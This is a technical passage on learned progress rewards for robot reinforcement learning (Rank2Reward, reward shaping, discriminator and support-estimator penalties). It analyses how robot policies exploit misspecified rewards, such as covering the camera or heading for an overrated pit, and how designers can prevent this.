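Apart from a constant, this is (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of levels, so an agent rewarded with plain differences has the same best policy as an agent rewarded with levels. *Robo-Dopamine* derives this result and calls the consequence a "semantic trap", in which the agent prefers a safe, nearly finished state to a risky attempt at finishing.

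Suppose the robot has reached progress of 0.9, and its next move will either complete the task or permanently reset progress to zero. If the reward is the plain difference in progress, success gives 0.1 and failure gives −0.9, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the reward is instead 1 for completing the task, any chance of success is better than waiting. Adding the discounted shaping term to that task reward keeps this preference and slightly penalizes waiting. With γ = 0.99, standing still at 0.9 loses 0.009 per step.

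*Robo-Dopamine* uses the discounted form and adds a reward of 1 once its estimate of progress reaches 0.95. On three real-robot tasks, average success was 85.0% with this shaping and 41.3% without it. Agents trained without it tended to stop in "good-enough" states. The theory predicts this result, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret. If the version without shaping also lost the reward for finishing, that alone could account for much of the drop.

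The plain form remains in use. *Grana* (2026) multiplies each undiscounted change in progress by a power of γ that depends on how far ahead the change lies, then adds up the results. It uses these totals to train a policy from recorded data.

### Ending early and lingering

When rollouts have a fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy receives the constant the same number of times. If the agent's behavior can end a rollout, the constant can change which policy is best.

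Suppose the system stops a rollout whenever the arm leaves its workspace, and let γ = 0.99. Under the log p reward, waiting at the start gives −0.693 per step, for a discounted return of about −69 if the rollout goes on indefinitely. Spending 50 steps at B's level and then staying at C returns about −15. The best policy is to drive the arm out of bounds on the first step, which returns more than −1. If success also ends the rollout, finishing quickly improves the return, but leaving the workspace still gives a higher one. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes the same bias for the negative rewards that some discriminators produce. It adds that the pressure to finish can help when the fastest route is the best one and does harm when the agent has to stay in good states.

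Positive rewards have the opposite effect and can discourage the agent from finishing. If the agent received p(s) instead of its logarithm and success ended the rollout, an agent that stayed just short of success at p = 0.95 could collect about 95 in total. Finishing would add less than 1 and end any further reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias and shows that an agent can prefer looping to finishing even if the discriminator recognizes expert actions perfectly.

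Yang and colleagues define their task with a finite horizon. If rollouts end only at the time limit, log p gives the agent no incentive to quit early, and reaching the open drawer quickly and staying there is what the designer wants. Someone who adds a safety stop to this setup should still apply the penalty for the steps the agent skipped, or apply a penalty at least as large for triggering the stop.

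When the reward is the plain difference between successive scores, ending a rollout at some level of progress is worth as much as staying at that level forever, since neither adds any further reward. This removes the agent's reason to hover before the finish, but it also means that a crash at 0.6 is penalized no more than a pause there.

### What recent systems pay for

The choice depends largely on whether the robot also has a signal of success. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, deliberately do without one. Their model watches the robot's video, reasons about it in words, and outputs a progress estimate p_t between −100 and 100. The reward is:

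r_t = ψ × clip(p_t, −c, c)

ψ sets the scale, and the clip limits estimates to ±c. Schroeder and colleagues tested potential-based shaping but found the level reward sufficient. Their robots started from random policies and learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks from this reward alone, so rewarding levels can work. Because there was no task reward, the shaping theorem was no reason to reward differences instead.

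Nie and colleagues do have a reward from the environment for completing the task, and Event2Reward adds discounted differences to it:

r_t = r_env + β[γp_(t+1) − p_t]

They set β to 1 and give final states a potential of zero, as the theorem requires. This raised the success rate by an average of 18.16 percentage points over the environment reward alone across 40 simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues also add a success signal, but they add it to undiscounted predictions of the time between neighboring frames.

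*AtomicRL* (2026) also adds shaping to a sparse task reward but omits it on the last step of a rollout. The final cancellation therefore doesn't happen, and the agent keeps some shaping reward that depends on its progress just before the end. The method also steadily reduces the weight of the shaping during training, which limits the effect of this leftover reward.

Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, but the agent may not find it any sooner. In Nie and colleagues' tests, agents trained with a rival progress model, Robometer, succeeded on 56.4% of attempts in one group of tasks, compared with 66.4% for agents that had only the sparse reward.

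In another experiment, they took a model already trained with time labels and continued training one copy only on which states were further along. This copy satisfied the most ordering constraints on held-out failures, 58.9% against 54.5% for a copy that also kept the time labels. But its outputs varied by only 0.002 on average within a rollout, compared with 0.51 for the copy that kept them, and it led to worse policy learning on all four tasks tested.

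## Why the ranking score misleads an agent that leaves the demonstrated path

The ranking loss compares only frames from the expert's videos. If no video shows the gripper behind the cabinet, the loss is the same whatever score the network gives such a frame. The network still outputs a score for it, but that score depends on how the network extrapolates from the frames it was trained on.

Wrong scores harm training only in states the agent visits. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so it visits many states that the expert never did, and training then teaches it to return to the ones that scored well.

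### A path around a wall

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time through the floor plan below, and the ranker receives its position (x, y) instead of an image. The robot starts at (0, 0). The goal is at the end of a corridor that runs along the row y = 4. A wall with one gap, at x = 0, separates the corridor from the room below. The expert always goes four squares up and then four to the right. The far corner of the room, at (6, 3), is a pit that the robot can enter but not leave.

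Let the score be a weighted sum of x and y. The expert travels equally far in both directions, so by symmetry the best fit weights them equally. On a scale that gives the goal a score of 2, the score is (x + y)/4:

| | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 (corridor) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 (goal) | – | – |
| y = 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 (pit) |
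| y = 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| y = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| y = 0 | 0.00 (start) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

This score puts all 36 pairs of the expert's nine positions in the right order, but it is badly wrong in the rest of the room. Every step to the right raises the score even though it takes the robot further from the only way out, and the pit scores higher than the goal.

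With log p as the reward, rollouts of 100 steps and no discounting, a robot that goes straight to the goal and stays there gets a total of −14.2, while one that goes to the pit gets −11.7. The better the agent is at maximizing this reward, the more reliably it ends up in the pit. Rewarding changes in the score instead doesn't help, because the robot then gets a total of 2.25 for going to the pit and 2 for going to the goal.

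A ranker that scored all 24 unvisited squares zero would have the same training loss, and its reward would lead the robot to the goal. Testing both rankers on more videos of the same route wouldn't distinguish them either.

### Why the agent finds the errors

Only one of the 24 unvisited squares scores higher than the goal, but an agent that maximizes the score heads for that square. The score's average accuracy across the room is therefore a poor measure of the risk that it will mislead the agent.

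Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyze the same problem in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 states are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring state is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 states, it is overrated by about 3.2, so a wider search makes the problem worse. These numbers are only an illustration, because a ranker gives similar images similar scores, so its errors are not independent, and the agent can only choose among states it can reach.

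An error can also harm training without scoring higher than the goal. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and opened the upper drawer further instead. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's own completion signal, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6.

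Robometer scored the wrong-drawer attempts no higher than the successes, but far higher than the other failures, which made up most of the robot's early behavior. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes departures from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each rollout's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common when it scores higher than the behavior it replaces. Because Robometer is not a frame ranker trained on one task, this experiment is evidence about the search, not about how such a ranker extrapolates.

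### The two-wall maze

Yang and colleagues show the problem with their own ranker in a two-dimensional maze with two walls. The agent starts at the top left, the goal is at the bottom right, and the state is the agent's position. They trained the ranker on 20 demonstrations and plotted p(s), the progress probability, over the whole maze. p(s) was high in regions the expert never entered, so an agent that always moved toward higher values would not necessarily reach the goal.

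This confirms that a trained ranker can make the kind of error shown in the floor plan above. It is weaker evidence that the error ruins learning, because Yang and colleagues don't report training an agent in the maze on the ranking score alone, and reinforcement learning takes more future steps into account than greedy climbing does. An agent could cross a low-scoring region to reach the goal, provided that the goal had the highest score of any place it could reach.

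### Do images make the problem smaller?

The maze may be an unusually hard case because a position is just two numbers. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the outputs of very wide feedforward networks with the common ReLU activation, trained by gradient descent, approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. A score that is rising where the demonstrations end can therefore keep rising beyond them.

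Networks that take images often give less extreme outputs on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs, mostly images, that were increasingly unlike their training data. The outputs tended to drift toward a constant close to the best single prediction that ignores the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal features, so the network's fixed bias terms determined most of the output. If a ranker behaved this way, a strange image would get a score near that constant rather than a very large one.

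The best constant prediction for a classifier is the overall frequency of each label, which is a sensible hedge. A ranking loss has no best constant because all constant scores fit the labels equally well, so it doesn't determine whether unfamiliar images score near a closed drawer or an open one. In the earlier drawer example, where the scores run from 0 to 3, unfamiliar images would earn a log p reward of −0.201 if they scored in the middle of the range, compared with −0.313 for touching the handle. Opening the drawer would still earn the most, but an agent that had not yet discovered how to open it would earn more by covering the camera than by reaching for the handle.

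Kang and colleagues also measured averages over whole datasets, whereas an agent looks for exceptions to those averages. They found that the drift did not hold for adversarial inputs, images altered to fool a network. A robot can't edit pixels, but it searches the images it can produce for ones that score well.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives examples of agents finding images that pixel-based reward models scored too highly. In a simulated lifting task, the agent dropped the object but still received a high predicted reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects. A simulated walker struck a walking pose and stood still. Xu and Denil also trained several reward models and used the lowest prediction. This helped the walker at first, but its performance soon deteriorated because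 none of the models was reliable in the states it had reached. These models learned from frames labeled with the true reward, not from frame order, so the examples don't show how often a ranker would fail in this way.

Pretrained encoders may reduce the risk because they have been trained on far more varied images than one task's demonstrations contain. Liu and colleagues got better results with pretraining, which is consistent with this, but they measured policy performance, not how the models scored unfamiliar frames.

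### Ranking alone in Meta-World

A more direct test is to train an agent without the discriminator. Yang and colleagues included a ranking-only agent in their Meta-World experiments but do not discuss its results in the text. The results are shown as learning curves for eight tasks. Each curve averages three training runs of 1.5 million steps, scored by the benchmark's hand-written reward.

| Task | Full Rank2Reward against the other methods | What follows for ranking alone |
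|---|---|---|
| Hammer, drawer open, button press, assembly | Clearly ahead of all of them | It did worse than the full method |
| Reach, door close | About level with the best | It did no better than roughly level |
| Push, door open | Behind the best, an optimal-transport method | Its place is unclear |

The table follows Yang and colleagues' summary of the curves, which groups the tasks the same way and gives no figures for ranking alone. They also state that every method achieved a return above zero, which requires only partial progress.

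The discriminator appears to have helped on four tasks, but each task had only three runs, and the comparison doesn't establish why it helped. Removing the discriminator removes the penalty on unfamiliar states, but it also removes a reward for resembling the expert, and that reward could speed up learning even if the ranker had no errors to exploit. The ranking-only agent could also have struggled because its reward was too flat near the end of the task. The curves would show exploitation only if they included the learned reward and it rose while the true return stayed low.

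### Three failures with different cures

Unfamiliar states explain some misleading scores, including those for the pit and the covered camera, but not all of them. In those two cases, a penalty on unfamiliar states can work. In the floor plan, a penalty of 0.03 for each step spent in the pit would be enough to make the goal the better destination. *PROGRESSOR* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by lowering its progress predictions on unfamiliar frames during training. Showing the reward model some bad attempts beforehand is less certain to work. Xu and Denil's training data came from every stage of learning, from random movement to expert behavior, and their agents still found states with undeservedly high rewards.

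Other frames score well because they look like progress even though the robot hasn't moved the object. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a robot misled Rank2Reward by making the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. The arm and the window always move together in the demonstrations, so a ranker can order the frames by the arm's position and ignore the window. Schroeder and colleagues found that all the models they reviewed made a related error, giving moderate progress scores when objects were merely close together or lined up. Some of those were general-purpose vision-language models trained on far more than one task, so unfamiliar images are probably not the whole explanation.

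A penalty can correct this error only if it responds to the detail that distinguishes the agent's frame from the expert's. A closed window with the arm at the far end of its stroke never appears in the expert's videos, and a discriminator trained on the agent's own frames could learn to recognize it. A gripper two millimeters short of the handle is harder to detect because almost every pixel matches an expert frame. If the gap isn't visible in the image, no penalty computed from that image will help.

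The ranker has also never seen a failed attempt. Nie and colleagues say that a model trained only on successes may predict rising progress while the robot stalls or goes backwards. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Dream2Reward* that progress rewards can stay high after a wrong move. Penalizing unfamiliar states doesn't supply the missing information about failures. A robot that grips the handle too weakly to pull it, and stays there, produces frames much like the expert's, so it avoids the penalty and keeps collecting the reward for reaching the handle. When a failed attempt does look unfamiliar, the penalty doesn't measure how close it came to success.

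Successful videos contain some information about failure, because playing them backwards shows progress being undone. Liu and colleagues train on reversed pairs for this reason. Without these pairs, performance dropped sharply on the basketball task and on pushing a kettle with a stick, where failed grasps are common. A Bradley-Terry ranker already uses this information, since reversing a pair changes its probability from P to 1 − P and flips its label, leaving the loss unchanged. That may be part of why Rank2Reward did well on one of Liu and colleagues' basketball examples, in which the robot gripped the ball but never lifted it. Its reward distinguished this partial success from a completed attempt.

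But a successful lift played backwards shows a ball being lowered in a firm grip. It doesn't show the ball slipping out and rolling off the table, so Nie and colleagues also train on real failures. They argue that labeling each attempt as a success or a failure is not enough, because a failed attempt can keep some of its progress and a successful one can include setbacks.

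## Adding a discriminator that penalizes unfamiliar states

Rank2Reward corrects the ranker with a discriminator, D(s), which distinguishes the expert's frames from the agent's and lowers the reward in states the agent visits more often than the expert did. Yang and colleagues derive the combined reward from a single objective, which is to make as much progress as possible while staying in roughly the same states as the expert.

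### Deriving the combined reward

Let d_agent(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and d_expert(s) the expert's share. The objective is to maximize

E[log p(s)] − α KL(d_agent, d_expert)

E means the average over the states the agent visits, and p(s) is the progress probability. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The weight α sets how much a mismatch costs. By definition,

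KL(d_agent, d_expert) = E[log(d_agent(s) / d_expert(s))]

This is also an average over the agent's states, so the two averages can merge into one. The minus sign turns the fraction upside down:

E[log p(s) + α log(d_expert(s) / d_agent(s))]

The expression in brackets is now a number for a single state, so it can serve as a reward.

Because of the direction of the divergence, the penalty is much larger for visiting states the expert never visits than for skipping states the expert does visit. The divergence is infinite if the agent spends any time in a state the expert never visits, but it is only ln 3, or about 1.1, if the agent skips two thirds of what the expert does and reproduces the remaining third faithfully.

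Neither distribution is known, and estimating how common an image is among all possible images is very difficult. A classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating either part. Suppose each training batch contains equal numbers of expert frames, labeled 1, and agent frames, labeled 0. The cross-entropy loss at state s is then proportional to

−d_expert(s) log D(s) − d_agent(s) log(1 − D(s))

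Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives d_expert/D = d_agent/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator satisfies

D(s) / (1 − D(s)) = d_expert(s) / d_agent(s)

For example, if a frame is three times as common in the videos as in the agent's experience, the best D is 0.75, and 0.75/0.25 is 3. Substituting this ratio gives the reward:

r(s) = log p(s) + α [log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

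The expression in brackets is the log odds that the frame came from the expert. A network that ends in a logistic function computes this number just before its last step, so a program can use it directly and avoid taking the logarithm of a D that has rounded to zero. An earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, uses the log odds alone as its reward, so Rank2Reward amounts to a weighted version of that reward plus a term that rewards progress.

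Yang and colleagues also write the reward without the logarithm, as p(s) × (D(s)/(1 − D(s)))^α. The logarithm of this product is the reward above, but the two forms can rank policies differently because an agent adds up its rewards over many steps. Take α = 1 and two policies whose frames all have p = 0.731. For the first policy, D is always 0.5. For the second, D is 0.95 on one step in ten and 0.05 on the rest. The logarithmic reward averages −0.313 for the first policy and −2.67 for the second. The product averages 0.731 for the first and 1.42 for the second, so it ranks the second policy higher even though that policy spends nine tenths of its time in unfamiliar states. The published algorithm uses the logarithmic form. The maze plots in the same paper show a third combination, D(s) × p(s), so they illustrate the idea but not the reward itself.

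### How much weight the penalty needs

Compare a state halfway through the task that looks like the expert's with a strange state that the ranker overrates.

| State | u | D | log p | Log odds | Reward, α = 1 | Reward, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, expert-like | 1 | 0.5 | −0.313 | 0 | −0.313 | −0.313 |
| Strange, overrated | 4 | 0.05 | −0.018 | −2.944 | −2.96 | −0.165 |

Relative to the other state, the strange state gets 0.295 more reward from the ranker and 2.944α less from the discriminator. The two rewards are therefore equal when α is about 0.1, and the strange state's is higher when α is smaller.

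The logarithm helps here because log p can't rise above zero, so a state can gain at most 0.313 over the halfway state, however badly the ranker overrates it. In the earlier floor plan, the pit scored slightly higher than the goal. If D is 0.5 at the goal and α = 0.1, a D of 0.42 in the pit would be enough to make the goal the better destination.

The same ceiling causes trouble when α is large. If the start has a score of zero, log p rises by only 0.693 over the whole task. At α = 1, a fall in D from 0.5 to 0.33 lowers the reward by the same amount, so a modest change in the discriminator's confidence can cancel all the reward for opening the drawer. The balance also depends on the scale of the ranking scores, which the ranker's labels don't determine, so a value of α that works with one ranker may be wrong for another.

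### What the objective asks for

If the agent could divide its time among states in any way it liked, the objective would have an exact solution. The bracketed reward can be rewritten as

α log(d_expert(s) × p(s)^(1/α) / d_agent(s))

The average reward is a constant minus α times the KL divergence from the agent's distribution to a target distribution. The agent maximizes this average by matching the target, which is the expert's distribution multiplied by p(s)^(1/α) and rescaled to sum to 1.

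In the drawer example, suppose the expert spends equal time with the drawer closed (A), with the gripper on the handle (B) and with the drawer open (C).

| α | Share at A (p = 0.5) | Share at B (p = 0.731) | Share at C (p = 0.953) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 33.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.15% | 6.6% | 93.2% |

With a large α, the target is a near copy of the expert's timing, while with a small α it is to finish the task and stay finished. A real arm can't achieve the last row, because the drawer starts closed and 0.15% of a 250-step rollout is less than half a step. Training can only bring the agent as close to the target as its movements allow.

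The target contains d_expert(s) as a factor, so under it the agent spends no time in a state that the expert never visits, however small α is. The strange state won in the worked example whenever α was below 0.1 because the example held D fixed. In training, a state's D and its reward fall as the agent visits it more often, provided that the discriminator is updated fast enough to track the agent's behavior. A D of 0.05 means that the agent visits the state 19 times as often as the expert. If the agent then visits it ten times as often as before, the best D drops to about 0.005 and the log odds to −5.25. At α = 0.1, the strange state's reward is then −0.54, well below the halfway state's.

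When the agent reaches the target distribution, every state has the same reward. In the last row of the table, A, B and C all have a reward of −0.151, because the discriminator's bonus for rarely visited states exactly offsets the ranker's higher scores for late ones. So a discriminator saved at the end of successful training is a poor reward for training a new agent from scratch.

### Training the policy and the discriminator together

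With the ranker already trained and frozen, the robot's practice repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and store what happens in the replay buffer.
2. At set intervals, draw a batch of expert frames and a batch of agent frames from the buffer, and update the discriminator to tell them apart.
3. Draw stored steps from the buffer, compute their rewards with the formula above, and update the policy.

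A program can compute log p once for each frame and store it, because the ranker doesn't change. It has to recompute the discriminator's part of the reward whenever it reuses a frame. Otherwise, a frame stored early in training would keep a score from an outdated version of the discriminator.

The reward contains d_agent, which changes whenever the policy does, but the policy update holds the reward fixed. This is valid for a small update. The change in d_agent inside the logarithm adds a term to the derivative of the objective, but that term sums to zero because the agent's shares of time always add up to 1.

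A large update can overshoot. Suppose that α = 1 and the agent matches the expert, so D is 0.5 everywhere. The reward is highest at C, and an agent that fully optimized it would spend all its time there instead of the 44% that is optimal under the objective. The next discriminator would cut C's reward to −1.15 and add large bonuses to the states the agent had stopped visiting, and the agent could then return to them too often. Frequent small updates to both networks reduce this oscillation.

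The discriminator also needs examples of a kind of state before it can learn to penalize it. In Yang and colleagues' two-wall maze, it initially gave higher values to most of the right half, whether or not the expert had been there, and separated the expert's route from the rest only as the policy trained. An agent can therefore still wander into an overrated state, and the discriminator makes that state less attractive only after enough visits.

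### Frames from older policies

The text of the Rank2Reward paper describes the agent's frames as on-policy, meaning that they come from the current policy. The algorithm draws them from the replay buffer, which also holds the work of earlier policies. If d_buffer(s) is the share of the buffer taken up by state s, the discriminator estimates d_expert/d_buffer, and the average penalty becomes α times

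E[log(d_buffer(s) / d_expert(s))] = KL(d_agent, d_expert) − KL(d_agent, d_buffer)

The last term is new. It rewards the agent for behaving differently from its own past.

Training the discriminator on the whole buffer can help when the agent learns a useful behavior. Suppose the current policy has just learned to grip the handle and spends 10% of its time there, the same as the expert. Earlier policies never gripped it, and the new rollouts make up a tenth of the buffer, so only 1% of the stored frames show a gripped handle. A discriminator trained on current frames would give those frames a D of 0.5 and no bonus. One trained on the whole buffer gives them a D of 0.91, which adds 2.3α to the reward.

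The same delay weakens the penalty on a newly found exploit. In Liu and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, the buffer held 150,000 steps, and training runs lasted 200,000. If the agent discovers a rewarding camera angle and holds it for 1,500 steps, those frames make up 1% of a full buffer. That state is then 100 times as common under the current policy as in the buffer, so the penalty is too small by α ln 100, or about 4.6α.

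Old frames are still useful because they show the agent's past failures. A discriminator trained only on the latest rollouts could stop penalizing a bad state once the agent no longer visits it. A reasonable compromise would be to draw most of the agent's frames from recent rollouts and a few from older ones.

A smaller mismatch is that uniform draws from the buffer ignore discounting. Yang and colleagues define the agent's distribution with discounting, so at γ = 0.99 a frame 100 steps into a rollout should have 0.37 times the weight of a frame at the start, but uniform draws weight them equally.

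### How the discriminator fails

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues point out in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) that a standard adversarial reward becomes tiny when the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained arm's frames. Rank2Reward's log odds instead become large and negative, and small differences in D produce large differences in reward. A D of 0.001 gives −6.9 and a D of 0.0001 gives −9.2. That gap of 2.3 may have nothing to do with the drawer, but at α = 1 it is more than three times the reward the ranker gives for the whole task. Clipping the log odds, say to between −3 and 3, would limit such differences.

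A saturated discriminator has near-perfect accuracy that doesn't fall during training. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) reports a related sign in IQ-MPC, an adversarial method whose critic also serves as the discriminator. If the agent imitates the expert well, the critic should value the data of both about equally. On a simulated reaching task, the gap between the two values stayed large throughout training. IQ-MPC already included a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply the critic's output can change between expert data and agent data. The penalty kept the gap from growing without limit but didn't close it.

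IQ-MPC's success rates on six Meta-World tasks ranged from 12% to 79%, and Li and colleagues attribute its failures to the same problem. IQ-MPC was their own earlier method, so careless tuning is a less likely explanation than it would be for a rival's method. The agents received position measurements instead of images, and the demonstrations included actions, so these figures don't carry over directly to Rank2Reward.

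With images, the discriminator can tell the agent's frames from the video frames using details unrelated to the task. Yang and colleagues list its sensitivity to background changes and moving scenes as a limitation. If somebody records the videos in the morning and the robot practices in the evening, the difference in light is enough to separate the two sets. A human hand in the videos is an even easier clue, because the robot's frames never contain one. D might then be 0.01 for every frame the agent produces, which subtracts the same 4.6α from every reward. A constant penalty doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones, so the agent is in effect training on the ranking score alone. If the agent can end a rollout early, the penalty also encourages it to do so.

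One way to detect this is to move the arm by hand into a pose from the videos, photograph it in the practice room, and compare the discriminator's scores for the photograph and the matching video frame. Using the same camera, lighting and robot for the videos and for practice removes the most obvious clues. Yang and colleagues suggest pretrained visual features as a further remedy.

Another weakness is that the labels record who produced a frame, not whether it was good. As Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Random Expert Distillation*, the discriminator treats everything the learned policy does as wrong, even when it is optimal. In principle this does no harm, because if the agent and the expert produce a frame equally often, the conflicting labels balance, D settles at 0.5 and the log odds are zero.

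The balance fails when the agent succeeds for longer than the expert did. Demonstration videos usually stop soon after the drawer opens. Suppose the last five of 100 frames show it open, while the agent opens it at step 50 of a 250-step rollout and holds it open. The open drawer then takes up 5% of the expert's frames and 80% of the agent's, so the best D is 0.06 and the log odds are −2.77. Even at α = 0.1, the reward for the open drawer is −0.33 per step, slightly less than the reward for touching the handle when D is 0.5, so the agent loses reward for completing the task. Repeating the last frame of each video to match the rollout's length would fix the proportions. The repeats should go only to the discriminator, since the ranker can learn nothing from two identical frames.

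A discriminator trained on few videos can also memorize them. In the 2019 experiments, an overly large discriminator gradually overfitted and gave arbitrary rewards in some regions. In a driving simulation with one human demonstration, an agent trained with GAIL often forgot how to avoid an obstacle after a discriminator update. It drove an average distance of 795 before colliding, on a track of length 7,485. Holding some expert videos out of the discriminator's training gives an early warning of memorization, because D will be high on the training videos and much lower on the held-out ones.

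An agent that has learned a task may later lose the ability to perform it. Li and colleagues report that IQ-MPC failed after extensive training on two simulated movement tasks, a running cheetah and a standing dog. They also compared gradient norms, which measure the size of the gradients used to update the network. On a hopping task, the norm averaged 324.8 for IQ-MPC, with a maximum of 8,538.6, and 1.3 for their non-adversarial replacement, with a maximum of 4.6. Gradient norms depend partly on how a loss is scaled, so the loss of performance is stronger evidence of instability. Yang and colleagues also report that keeping adversarial training stable is an unsolved problem for their method.

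### Measuring familiarity from the expert's frames alone

Many of these problems arise because the discriminator learns from the agent's changing behavior. A support estimator, which estimates whether a state appears in the demonstrations, learns only from those demonstrations, so it doesn't change once the agent starts practicing.

One way to build the discriminator is to use random network distillation, which *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced to encourage agents to explore. A target network with random, fixed weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on the training data. The predictor's error is small on familiar inputs and tends to be large on unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on a given digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. Wang and colleagues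 (2019) found that ordinary training doesn't teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible input, which could happen in theory and would make the error useless.

Exploration methods reward a large error. Random expert distillation trains the predictor on the expert's data and rewards a small one:

r = exp(−σL)

L is the squared prediction error, and σ is set so that most expert data gets a reward close to 1. Wang and colleagues tested this fixed reward on five simulated control tasks with four demonstrations each. It performed comparably to GAIL or better on four of them, and its results tended to vary less. On a walking task, it scored 4,481 with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL scored 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. In the driving simulation, the fixed reward averaged 4,825.

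However, two of the five control tasks worked well only when the policy started from behavioral cloning, which isn't possible with passive video. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed support reward can work poorly at the start of training. If the agent's behavior is far from the expert's, exp(−σL) is close to zero everywhere the agent goes, so the agent can't use the reward to work out how to improve.

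Sparse data is another problem for the support reward. When Wang and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations in their 2020 experiments, it scored 1,057 on a hopping task, while GAIL scored 3,827. With full demonstrations in the 2019 paper, both scored about 3,600. Video normally provides every frame, but a handful of videos may still cover few starting positions.

These experiments used the expert's actions as well as its states. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) describes a version that needs no actions. Its networks take a state and the next state as input, so the method could in principle work on pairs of video frames. The method was designed for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, not for a robot that is still practicing.

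No published system appears to combine a support estimator of this kind with a frame ranker. The combination would be simple to write down. The logarithm of the support reward is −σL, which could replace the discriminator's log odds:

r(s) = log p(s) − ασL(s)

The ranker would supply some of the guidance that a support reward lacks early in training. The agent could stay at an open drawer without increasing the penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on how often the agent visits. The designer could also test the whole reward on deliberately strange photographs before the robot moved.

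But a fixed penalty doesn't adapt when the agent exploits it. If the predictor has a small error on some strange frame, the agent can find that frame and keep collecting the reward, whereas a discriminator would eventually learn to penalize it. A support estimator also can't distinguish the details that matter from those that don't. It may count a robot that only mimes opening a window as familiar, because most of the picture matches the expert's videos.

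Images are a further difficulty. Li and colleagues found that their own density-based reward failed on high-dimensional tasks when they computed it from raw observations, but worked when they computed it from the compact internal code of a world model, a network that learns to predict the effects of the agent's actions. The tasks they call high-dimensional had 67 or 223 numbers per observation, while an 84-by-84-pixel color image has 21,168. A version for video would therefore almost certainly need an encoder to compress the frames.

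Their method, which reached success rates of 81% to 99% on the six Meta-World tasks, also uses a reward that changes with the agent's behavior. Unlike a discriminator, it doesn't need a classifier to separate the expert's data from the agent's. It trains one predictor on each set of data, and the reward is four fifths of the expert's familiarity score minus a fifth of the agent's. This lowers the reward in states the agent already knows well, which encourages it to explore when it is still far from the expert.

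The 2020 method by Wang and colleagues keeps the discriminator and multiplies its reward by the fixed support score, so a state gets a high reward only if both values are high. On a simulated humanoid, this raised the average score only from 10,133 to 10,590, but the standard deviation fell from 1,859 to 52 because the agent no longer fell occasionally. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked noticeably worse in preliminary tests, since a high value from one could make up for a low value from the other.

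## Training the policy, and what the combined reward achieved

The combined reward gives one number per camera frame, so it can replace the hand-written reward in almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues used one algorithm in simulation and another on a real arm, where practice takes far longer. Their simulated agents practiced for 1.5 million steps per task. In *Watch and Match*, Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) ran a similar real arm at about 6,000 steps an hour, and at that rate 1.5 million steps would take 250 hours.

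### How the policy learns from the reward

The simulated agents used DrQ-v2, whose critic learns from short stretches of stored experience. For each stretch, the program adds the discounted rewards to the critic's discounted estimate of everything that follows. For example, suppose the arm goes from the closed drawer (A) to the handle (B) to the open drawer (C) in three steps, with γ = 0.99 and the discriminator at 0.5 throughout. The rewards are −0.693, −0.313 and −0.049, which total −1.05 after discounting. Holding the drawer open from then on has a value of about −4.9, or −4.75 after discounting. The critic should therefore learn a value of about −5.8 for the first step. Staying at A forever has a value of −69, so the actor shifts toward actions that lead to the handle.

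Yarats and colleagues trained two critics and used the lower of their values to avoid overestimates. This helps with errors in the critics but not in the reward, because if the ranker overrates a state, both critics learn the same inflated value.

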